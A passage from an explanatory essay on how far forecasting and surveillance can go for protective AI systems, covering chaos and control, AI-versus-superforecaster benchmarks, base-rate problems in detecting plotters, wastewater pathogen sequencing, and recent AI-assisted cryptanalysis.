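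If they are right, leaving out detail makes a model better at forecasting but less useful as evidence about the limits of forecasting. It may also make the model less useful for protection. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that AI weather models struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. Predicting those extremes matters more for protection than predicting ordinary rain.

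### What remains predictable beyond the horizon

Chaos destroys information about which event will happen and when, but it often leaves averages and frequencies predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next spring, even though weather records show how often it rains there in April. An engineer who knows how often a river reaches a certain height can build a levee without knowing the date of the next flood.

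Some forecasts fall between these two. In a competition that ECMWF launched in 2025, teams predict temperature, rainfall and pressure three and four weeks ahead. They divide the usual range for the season into fifths and give the probability of each, rather than predicting each day's weather (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026). A forecast that the odds favor a warm fortnight is compatible with a two-week limit on predicting daily weather. This matters for claims like the one in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026), which presents the model as a challenge to fifty years of chaos theory.

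Better methods still help here. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes MicroDuet, a system that combines corrected forecasts from a conventional model and an AI model. In autumn 2025 it came first for every variable and lead time, ahead of six national and international forecasting centers and 34 other teams. For rainfall, all six centers' forecasts did worse than the historical average, even after correction for known biases. The centers had evidently not used all the predictive information available to them.

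Slowly changing conditions can also make some prediction possible past the horizon. El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, shift the odds of different kinds of weather for months. ECMWF attributes the modest skill of its seasonal forecasts in 2025 partly to the absence of a strong El Niño or La Niña.

Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the frequencies of events can be hard to predict. Chaos may be *non-stationary*, which means the frequencies change unpredictably. A levee built for the last century's floods may then be too low for the next century's, and no one could learn this by studying the old records. Chaos may also be *multistable*, which means the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. A forecaster who can't tell which pattern is coming doesn't know which set of frequencies to use. Some regularities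 may remain even in these situations, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed, but it could not recover the information that chaos had destroyed.

### Steering a system that nobody can forecast

Heninger anticipates the objection that some people are far better at pinball than others, which the pinball argument would seem to rule out. He answers that experts catch the ball on the flippers, aim it carefully at a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

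The calculation limits how far ahead a player can predict the path of a ball that nobody touches, but it doesn't limit the player's score. If unpredictability alone ruled out competence, people could not do much in a chaotic world, and they plainly can. To show that chaos tightly limits performance on a protective task, one must show that the task requires predictions that chaos rules out.

Often it doesn't, because correction can take the place of prediction. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly hoped to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Suppose that a controller measures the system at regular intervals τ and each time pushes it back to within δ of where it should be. Between corrections the error grows to δ e^(λτ), so it stays within the tolerated size Δ as long as

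δ e^(λτ) ≤ Δ, or equivalently τ ≤ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The right-hand side is the same T as before, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. For a controller, T is the longest permissible gap between corrections, and a controller that always corrects within that time can maintain control indefinitely.

In Heninger's game, predicting 12 bounces requires atomic precision. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to place it only to within 4 mm, because one bounce turns a 4 mm error into 2 cm. Quick corrections can therefore make up for a lack of precision, and a fast, crude controller may do better than a highly intelligent forecaster who cannot touch the ball.

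Chaos helps the controller in one respect, because small pushes grow as fast as small errors. A nudge of one micrometer moves the ball by about 1.6 cm six bounces later. But the nudge is useful only if the controller knows where the ball would have gone without it, so the nudge has to be larger than the measurement error. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only four bounces, but it allows nudges a thousand times weaker. Better measurement can therefore be very useful to a controller with little force available, even when it adds little to the forecast.

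In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modeled how people adapt to a changing environment. They found that short-range predictions could be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adapting was expensive and the distant future was very uncertain.

To control a chaotic system, though, the controller must keep measuring it, be able to push it hard enough in the right place, and never be absent for longer than T. Today's weather forecasters meet only the first requirement, since they measure the atmosphere continually but cannot push a hurricane off course. A protective system that relied on steering would also need standing access to whatever it steered, which people might reasonably refuse to give it. More intelligence might make the pushes smaller or better aimed, but the system would still need sensors and people's permission.

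### Which protective tasks need long forecasts

The limit on prediction matters when responding to a threat takes longer than the forecast horizon. Moving people out of a cyclone's path takes days, and forecasts of its track reach that far, so an extra day of warning can save lives. Warning beyond the time needed to evacuate is worth much less. Deflecting an asteroid might take many years, but its path is usually predictable for decades, so a slow response can still begin in time.

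Containing an outbreak depends mainly on fast correction. The number of cases grows exponentially at first, as errors do. Suppose cases double every three days in the city that samples its wastewater once a week. With the original average delay of five and a half days, the outbreak grows 3.6-fold before the warning. Instant analysis cuts the delay to three and a half days and the growth to 2.2-fold. If the city also samples daily, the average delay is half a day and the outbreak grows by only 12 percent. A forecast of where the disease would appear next year would help, but the city can contain the outbreak without one. Keeping a power grid stable also depends mainly on fast correction, since operators have seconds to respond to a fault and no use for a forecast of it a month ahead.

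Long forecasts matter most where the response is slow, too expensive to prepare everywhere, and useless after the event. Building a levee takes years, so planners have to decide from frequencies which towns get one. If the frequencies are stable, a modestly capable system can estimate them about as well as the records allow. If they are shifting, the decision may be wrong whatever the intelligence of the system that makes it. (Wars and deliberate attacks raise further difficulties, because people can react to a forecast.)

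A more capable system could still help with such tasks by speeding up the response rather than extending the forecast. If flood barriers that now take years to build could go up in a week, a town could wait for the weather forecast before deciding whether to build one. Once a system's forecasts are close to the prediction horizon, making it more capable would help more with designing such barriers than with predicting floods.

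## How far human threats can be forecast

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead a storm is predictable because they know the equations that govern it. Nobody has such equations for human threats such as coups and terrorist plots, so estimates of how far ahead these can be forecast have to rely on analogy and on the track records of human and machine forecasters.

Barak and Edelman compare human societies to the weather because small differences matter in both, though they don't claim that societies meet the formal definition of chaos. Societies also contain many people whose individual behavior is hard to predict. Forecasts about societies should therefore also reach a point where a brilliant analyst does no better than a mediocre one who assumes that the next decade will resemble the last.

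In Barak and Edelman's sketch, a good forecast takes more skill as the horizon lengthens, until the event becomes unpredictable and skill no longer helps. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters. Tetlock advises forecasters to work on questions in the "Goldilocks zone" and to skip those that a rule of thumb can answer or on which sophisticated models do no better than chance. For example, whether the United States will bomb Canada next month is too easy to need much thought, and which countries will be at war in 2090 is probably too hard.

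The benefit of more intelligence to a protective system then depends on how many threats fall inside the zone and whether a more capable system can push the zone's far edge outward. Barak and Edelman think the long-term strategies of companies and countries lie well beyond that edge, but they don't estimate where it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a stronger claim. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error" from randomness in the events themselves, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. If machines came to forecast next month's events far better than any person, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong, but Barak and Edelman could still be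 right about the distant future. The stronger claim is therefore easier to test.

### The error that no forecaster can remove

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

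p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the error the forecaster adds by giving f instead of the true chance p. If p is 0.3, the best possible expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.4 can expect 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22.

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An error of ten percentage points worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, which luck can easily hide. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3 and another says 0.4 on a long series of independent events that each have a 0.3 chance. The better forecaster's score is worse by 0.13 whenever the event happens and better by 0.07 whenever it doesn't. It takes about 340 questions before the average difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold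 for taking a difference seriously. Forecasters who tie on fifty questions may therefore still differ by enough to affect a decision.

The Brier score is even less sensitive for rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance that a certain group will attempt a massacre this year rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A forecaster who misses the change loses only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001 of a point. Noticing such a change may be the most valuable thing a protective system does, but it would barely improve the system's average Brier score on a leaderboard.

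### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions cover only events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorized the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) later reported parity with superforecasters, but on questions whose answers were already known, where a search can accidentally turn up the outcome.

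Each round now has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting platforms.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like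 skill because they often require judgment about novel events.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from a single session in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

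The more serious objection is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the market price instead of forecasting. Entrants see each market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

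In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a pure copier would score. The benchmark converts Brier scores to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecast | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
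| The market's price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entrants, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since with so many entrants a couple will look better by luck. The two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, each pass the test when considered separately, which Dominus thinks is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The test was also somewhat harder than it sounds because it used the market price on the due date, which was ten days more recent than the price entrants saw. There is decent evidence that both added information beyond the market price, but not much evidence about which added more, especially as the superforecasters' record covers only 57 resolved market questions.

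The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, to replace the 2024 baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, already compares people and machines on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a negligible 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

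AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, even when the humans compete as a team. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their prediction about forecasting among those that events have refuted or soon will refute. The results so far neither refute nor confirm the prediction, which allows for AI matching humans.

### Why matching people does not locate the ceiling

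A steadily improving machine has to pass through the human level at some point, so matching people doesn't show that it is near a ceiling. In chess, people and machines were about even in the 1990s, but that was far from perfect play. A computer first beat the world champion in 1997, when a one-pawn handicap was still enough to put people back in front. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the machines' lead today at about 2.4 pawns.

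Unlike chess, however, forecasting involves a great deal of hidden information. Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues that forecasting is already close to its limit. In the study, the markets' errors were only 3 percent smaller than those of simple statistical models for football games, and 6 percent smaller for box-office revenue. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games hard to predict, while world politics has no such rules. Good forecasters beat a constant answer of 50 percent by about 0.04 Brier points on sports and about 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions.

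The same essay gives a rough estimate of the upper limit of forecasting skill, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three analogies, including one with chess, put the limit at 56, 65 and 85. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to events that will happen. A forecaster at those limits would give them 54, 56 or 62 percent on average. Even the highest of these is far from the 100 percent that perfect foresight would give, and the range is wide mostly because so little is known about the limit.

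A better method would be to give successive generations of models the same questions and evidence, and record how much each generation improves at each horizon. Suppose error scores across three generations fell from 0.20 to 0.17 to 0.15 for forecasts a week ahead, but went only from 0.240 to 0.239 to 0.239 for forecasts a year ahead. That would be good evidence for Barak and Edelman's view, because extra ability would still be improving short-range forecasts after it had stopped improving long-range ones. If the year-ahead scores also kept improving, the models would not yet have reached the ceiling.

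Published trends don't separate the horizons in this way. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, cites an estimate that the best language models' scores on ForecastBench were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. But that figure mixes questions about next week with questions about next year. Some ForecastBench questions look up to ten years ahead, but those that have resolved mostly had the shortest horizons. So we have plenty of evidence that reasoning still helps with short-range forecasts, but very little about the longer-range ones where Barak and Edelman expect it to fail.

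A flat curve wouldn't prove that the models had reached the ceiling, because models with similar training may share a blind spot. A forecaster who knew only Laplace's rule, for example, would keep giving heads a probability near 50% on a coin that alternated between heads and tails. One check is whether a simple correction improves the forecasts, because no correction could improve a forecast that already made the best use of its information. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that rescaling the probabilities given by Metaculus's 2025 bots improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, as much as a year's progress on ForecastBench.

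Market prices fail the same check, most severely at long range. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares prices on the exchange Kalshi with how often the events occurred. It summarizes the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when prices are right on average and higher when they are too close to 50 percent. The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before an event to 1.32 more than a month ahead. A political contract that costs 70 cents a week beforehand pays out about 83 percent of the time. A forecaster who trusted that price would lose 0.13², or about 0.017 points, because of an error that a good statistician could correct. Even if the best possible accuracy is lower for long-range questions, the crowd has evidently not reached it.

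The most direct way to find a ceiling on forecast accuracy is to learn the true chance p of an event, but we can't measure that from history, which runs only once. In *Freeciv*, a computer game about rival civilizations, researchers can reload a saved position and play on from it repeatedly. If one side conquers its neighbor in 30 of 100 replays, then p is about 0.3, and no forecaster who sees only that position can expect to score better than about 0.21. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the game to study AI forecasts. Repeating this for positions 10, 50 and 200 turns before the outcome would show how the ceiling changes with the forecast horizon, at least in a world much simpler than ours.

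The institute uses the game mainly to test forecasts of what would happen if someone took a given action. Protection needs this skill more than ordinary forecasting, because a protective system has to know how much an action would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is. When the institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on "if" questions, so parity on ForecastBench probably overstates how ready the systems are to judge protective actions.

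### Individual lives and outbreaks of war

Most ForecastBench questions are about widely followed public events. But a threat may begin with one person whom nobody is watching, and predictions about individual lives have a poor record.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers withheld the outcomes for some of the families to test the predictions.

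R² measured the accuracy of the predictions, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model using four variables that a researcher had picked in advance. The size of the error depended far more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used.

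Predictions near a ceiling would produce that pattern, though the methods predate today's AI and the teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from. For a follow-up paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They separate irreducible error, which comes from information the data don't contain, from learning error, which comes from having too few examples or an unsuitable model. A smarter analyst, or the same analyst with data on a million families, could reduce the learning error but couldn't recover something the survey never asked about or an event that happened when the child was twelve.

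Wars leave much better records, and forecasters can say with some confidence where violence will continue, but predicting where it will start is far harder. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) tried to predict violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, which they chose because the data were unusually good. They used two decades of local data with hundreds of risk factors. Their models reliably identified persistently violent places but did poorly on new outbreaks and escalations.

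People in a persistently violent district already know that it is dangerous, so a warning is worth most in a place that has been at peace. But such a place has little past violence to base a forecast on. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, instead used the changing topics of about four million newspaper articles, which gave useful warnings even for countries without recent conflict. Their software measured only how much of the news was about each topic. A system that understood the articles might get more out of them, so further reasoning could well still improve these forecasts.

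War forecasters also need to predict a war's size, since a few conflicts account for a large share of all war deaths. VIEWS, a research project that forecasts armed conflict, therefore asked teams in a recent competition for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, instead of one best guess. Two systems might give the same most likely toll for a country, usually zero, but differ tenfold on the chance of a catastrophe. Because catastrophes are rare, it would take many years of outcomes to tell which system is right.

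### What richer data can add

The best Brier score a forecaster can expect is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event given what the forecaster knows. If 30 percent of the groups on a watch list will turn violent and nothing on file distinguishes them, the best possible score is 0.21, however intelligent the forecaster. If a new source then reveals that half the groups have a 10 percent chance of turning violent and the other half a 50 percent chance, the best possible score improves to 0.17, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5. Better reasoning could not have achieved this improvement with the old files because they contained nothing to separate the two halves.

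ForecastBench contains a real example. Its own models, which have no access to news, score barely better than a coin without the market price and about 16 points better with it. A single up-to-date number raised their scores more than three times as much as the gap between copying the price and matching the superforecasters. (The comparison flatters data a little, since a price also contains the traders' reasoning.)

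The Fragile Families Challenge, with its 13,000 variables, showed that more data doesn't automatically improve a forecast. The data has to cover things that affect the outcome and that existing records don't reveal. Much of this information doesn't exist until shortly before the event. A survey at age nine can't record a quarrel at age fourteen, and no file contains a plot that nobody has thought of yet. New observations can therefore improve a forecast when further study of old records can't, but only by forecasting less far ahead, so the warning comes late and is useful only if the response is quick.

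People who plan an attack can deliberately limit how well anyone can predict it. Attackers who are equally willing to strike either of two railway stations can choose by tossing a coin. Before the toss, the best forecast for each station is 50 percent, and its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing. A superintelligence that understood the attackers perfectly would do no better. After the toss, a junior officer who overheard them discussing the result would know which station to guard, unless the attackers found out and tossed again.

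## What surveillance can extract from its data

The attackers' coin toss illustrates a limit on all surveillance. Analysis can extract information about a threat from observations, but it can't add information that the observations lack. Information theorists call the exact form of this rule the *data-processing inequality*.

### The data-processing inequality

Let X be the fact that a protective system wants to know, Y its observations, and Z whatever it concludes from them. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for a perfect reasoner who has seen Y. The difference is the information that Y carries about X:

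I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If the system works out Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose an informant reports the result of the attackers' coin toss and is right nine times in ten. The report carries 0.53 bits about the target. Analysts may translate it, summarize it or give it to the most intelligent system ever built, but the result will never carry more than 0.53 bits or identify the right station more than 90 percent of the time. A second informant, independent and equally reliable, raises the total to 0.74 bits. The two agree 82 percent of the time, and when they agree they are right almost 99 percent of the time.

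Background knowledge counts as part of Y. A reasoner who knows that these attackers have always avoided stations with police posts has an extra observation. A system with more background knowledge can therefore infer more from the same camera footage without violating the inequality.

The best possible detector for any given data uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the threat is real than if it isn't. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that flagging the cases with the highest ratios catches at least as many threats as any other method with the same rate of false alarms. A system that already calculates these ratios correctly can catch more threats from the same data only by lowering its cutoff, which also causes more false alarms.

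### Ten plotters among a hundred million people

That ceiling may be far above present performance, especially when the target is rare. Suppose 10 people in a population of 100 million are planning an attack, a *base rate* of 1 in 10 million. A test flags 99 percent of the plotters, along with some innocent people.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
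|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 91% |

The test in the top row classifies 99.9 percent of people correctly, but it flags about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. If checking one person takes a week, checking everyone flagged would take about 1,900 years of work. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million, it would take about two years. The detection rate is the same in every row, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

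Suppose a population of 100 million includes ten plotters, and people's records contain several independent clues, each true of every plotter and of one innocent person in ten. A system that has found two of the clues flags a million innocent people as well as the ten plotters. With four clues it flags 10,000 innocent people, and with seven it flags 10. Each new clue cuts the number of innocent people flagged by a factor of ten, so more intelligence keeps helping a lot as long as there are clues left to find. But if the records contain only four, the system still flags 10,000 innocent people however intelligent it becomes. Real clues overlap, and some plotters lack them, but real records also contain a limited number of clues.

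### Data mining for terrorists

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American officials considered searching the whole population's records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this cannot work. They cite a calculation that a search of nearly 300 million Americans with 99 percent accuracy would flag about 3 million people as potential terrorists.

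That number follows from a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 and doesn't show that a much lower rate is impossible. Jonas and Harper's more important argument is that terrorist attacks provide no pattern to learn. Companies that look for credit card fraud can learn from many thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) similarly concluded that data mining helps less against terrorism than against consumer fraud, because so little is known about which patterns indicate a terrorist. The council also expected significant rates of false positives even from well-managed programs. According to the blog The Noisy Channel (2008), the council's report called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible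 as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

Others disagreed at the time, including Taipale (2007), who told a Senate committee that counterterrorism needed predictive tools. The shortage of past cases limits a method that learns only from them, but a more capable reasoner might work out what a plot requires, such as certain chemicals and somewhere to mix them, without having seen one before. In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, the shortage causes learning error rather than irreducible error. How accurate prediction can become depends on whether plotters' records differ from everyone else's at all, and plotters can try to make theirs look the same.

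Jonas and Harper's main example is ambiguous. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched American records and listed the 1,200 people he thought most dangerous. Five of the 19 hijackers were on the list. Jonas and Harper treat this as a failure because more than 99 percent of the people listed were not hijackers. But one in 240 people on the list was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million American residents. Hijackers were therefore about 66,000 times as common on the list, which was short enough for investigators to check. However, Asher chose what to look for, including religion and ethnicity, when everyone already knew who the attackers were, so the result is weak evidence of what the same search would have found in August 2001.

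Jonas and Harper prefer to start with known suspects and follow their connections, which raises the share of plotters among the people tested. Suppose a suspect has 1,000 contacts and five of them belong to the plot. A test that catches 99 percent of plotters and flags 1 innocent person in 100 will probably find all five, along with about ten innocent contacts. The same test would flag about a million innocent people if it were used on a population of 100 million.

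This approach could have worked in 2001. Two of the hijackers were already suspects, had driver's licenses and bank accounts in their real names, and had lived together in San Diego, where one was in the phone book. Other hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer number. The CIA learned in March 2000 that one of the two suspects had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI. When the FBI began looking for the other in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent with no experience of counterterrorism leads. Jonas and Harper conclude that the government needed better focus rather than new technology. The same facts also show that a system that read every file and never lost track of a suspect could have done much better with the data the government already had.

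### The predictability of human movement

Song and colleagues tried in 2010 to measure a ceiling directly, for predictions of where a person will be next. As *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) recounts, they used three months of phone records from about 50,000 people, which give a rough location each time someone uses the phone. From each person's sequence of locations they estimated the entropy H, the average uncertainty about the next location for someone who knows all the earlier ones. The highest possible share of correct predictions, Π, then follows from

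H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where N is the number of places the person visits. For someone who visits 50 places and has an entropy of 0.76 bits, Π is 0.93. Song and colleagues found limits close to 93 percent for nearly everyone.

*An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that this high figure mostly reflects people staying where they are. If someone travels to work each morning and home each evening, a forecaster who always answers "the same place as an hour ago" is right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92 percent of the time. If the forecaster instead answers "the same place as ten minutes ago" every ten minutes, the answer is right almost 99 percent of the time, but the forecaster still predicts neither journey. The paper puts the limit for predicting movement between places at about 71 percent. A protective system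 following a suspect needs to predict the journeys, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Estimates of the limit on prediction can also be too low. Song and colleagues estimated entropy with a method from data compression, which shortens a sequence by finding repeated patterns in it. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the method needs very long sequences. On shorter ones it misses patterns, overestimates the entropy and so puts the limit too low. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also notes that the estimate converges to the true entropy only as the record grows without end. Lu and colleagues later put the limit at 88 percent, but some of their own predictions were more accurate than that, so it was not a ceiling for those people. They attributed this to changes in people's habits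 during the study.

A compression program can detect only some patterns. Like Laplace's rule applied to the alternating coin, it treats the rest as noise, so a smarter forecaster may beat the limit estimated with it. The estimate also covers only forecasts based on past locations. A text message arranging to meet at a café could reveal the next location.

### Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens

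The limit is easier to find in wastewater, because a sample may contain no trace of the virus. Untargeted sequencing, which Esvelt recommended for surveillance, produces a huge number of short genetic fragments called reads, most of which are unrelated to human viruses. If a laboratory sequences n reads and a virus makes up a fraction a of them, the laboratory can expect to find n × a reads from that virus.

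*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) estimated the fraction of wastewater sequencing reads that come from a virus by combining data from earlier sequencing studies with local infection rates. In a week when 1 percent of people catch a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, the virus makes up between 3.8 in 10 billion and 2.4 in 10 million of the reads, depending on the study. A laboratory that sequenced a billion reads would therefore find about 240 from the virus at the high end and an average of 0.38 at the low end. At the lower rate, about two thirds of the data sets would contain no reads from the virus, so no analysis could distinguish them from the data of a city without it.

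Grimm and colleagues also calculated the cost of detecting such a virus by the time a given share of people had been infected, assuming the alarm required 100 viral reads.

| Study supplying the estimate | Weekly reads needed to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect at 1% | Yearly cost to detect at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 430 million | $144,000 | $2 million |
| Middle | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
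| Least sensitive | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

In a city of a million people, the alarm would come after 10,000 infections at the 1 percent level and after 100 at the 0.01 percent level. A more intelligent system might recognize a new virus from ten reads instead of 100, which would cut the sequencing required tenfold. But it would still need at least one read, so better analysis alone can't cut the requirement more than a hundredfold. The studies differ by about 600-fold, and Grimm and colleagues think differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain much of this.

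The method can be extremely sensitive with enough reads. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of wastewater from more than a million people in the Chicago area. Of more than 900 million reads, 43 came from the measles virus, and a genetic comparison linked them to one infected child, apparently the only case in the area. SecureBio Detection (2026), which works with the same monitoring network, cautions that one success doesn't show how many cases the network misses.

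The result also came late. Workers collected the sample on September 14, 2025, and Poretsky and colleagues received the data on October 3. In those 19 days, an outbreak that doubles every three days would grow about 80-fold. By March 2026 the network's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying health officials was seven days, in which the same outbreak would grow fivefold. AI models had by then cut the work of reviewing suspicious reads by about 80 percent, according to SecureBio Detection. But even if analysis were instant, the samples would still take time to transport and sequence.

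Coverage is another limit. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that the network was processing samples from twenty American cities in October 2025. An outbreak that begins anywhere else does not appear in the data until an infected person reaches a monitored area.

### Encryption and the cost of computation

The data-processing inequality concerns what a perfect reasoner could learn with unlimited time. It doesn't account for how much work the reasoning takes. An encrypted message can contain complete information about a plot and still be unreadable in practice, and whether more intelligence would help depends on how the plotters encrypted it.

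The *one-time pad* encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is just as long and is never used again. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six encrypted letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK and another into PICNIC. Since all keys are equally likely, the letters carry no information about which message was sent, and a superintelligence could only guess from the context. To do better, it would have to obtain the key or catch the sender using it twice. The method is inconvenient because the two parties must first share a secret key as long as everything they will ever write to each other.

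Most encryption relies on difficult computation instead. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone may know a large number that is the product of two secret primes. That number determines the primes, so an eavesdropper has all the information needed and only has to compute them. Intelligence helps with this. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found more efficient ways to forge signatures and factor keys in an old version of RSA. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the security engineer Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing software, then factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of processor time.

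AI has also weakened newer methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, reduces the number of possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model also found a weakness in a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric encryption standard. Each attack cost about $100,000 to develop, and neither immediately affected systems in use.

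In late November 2026, rumors circulated that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim (Tangermann 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). On December 2, American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

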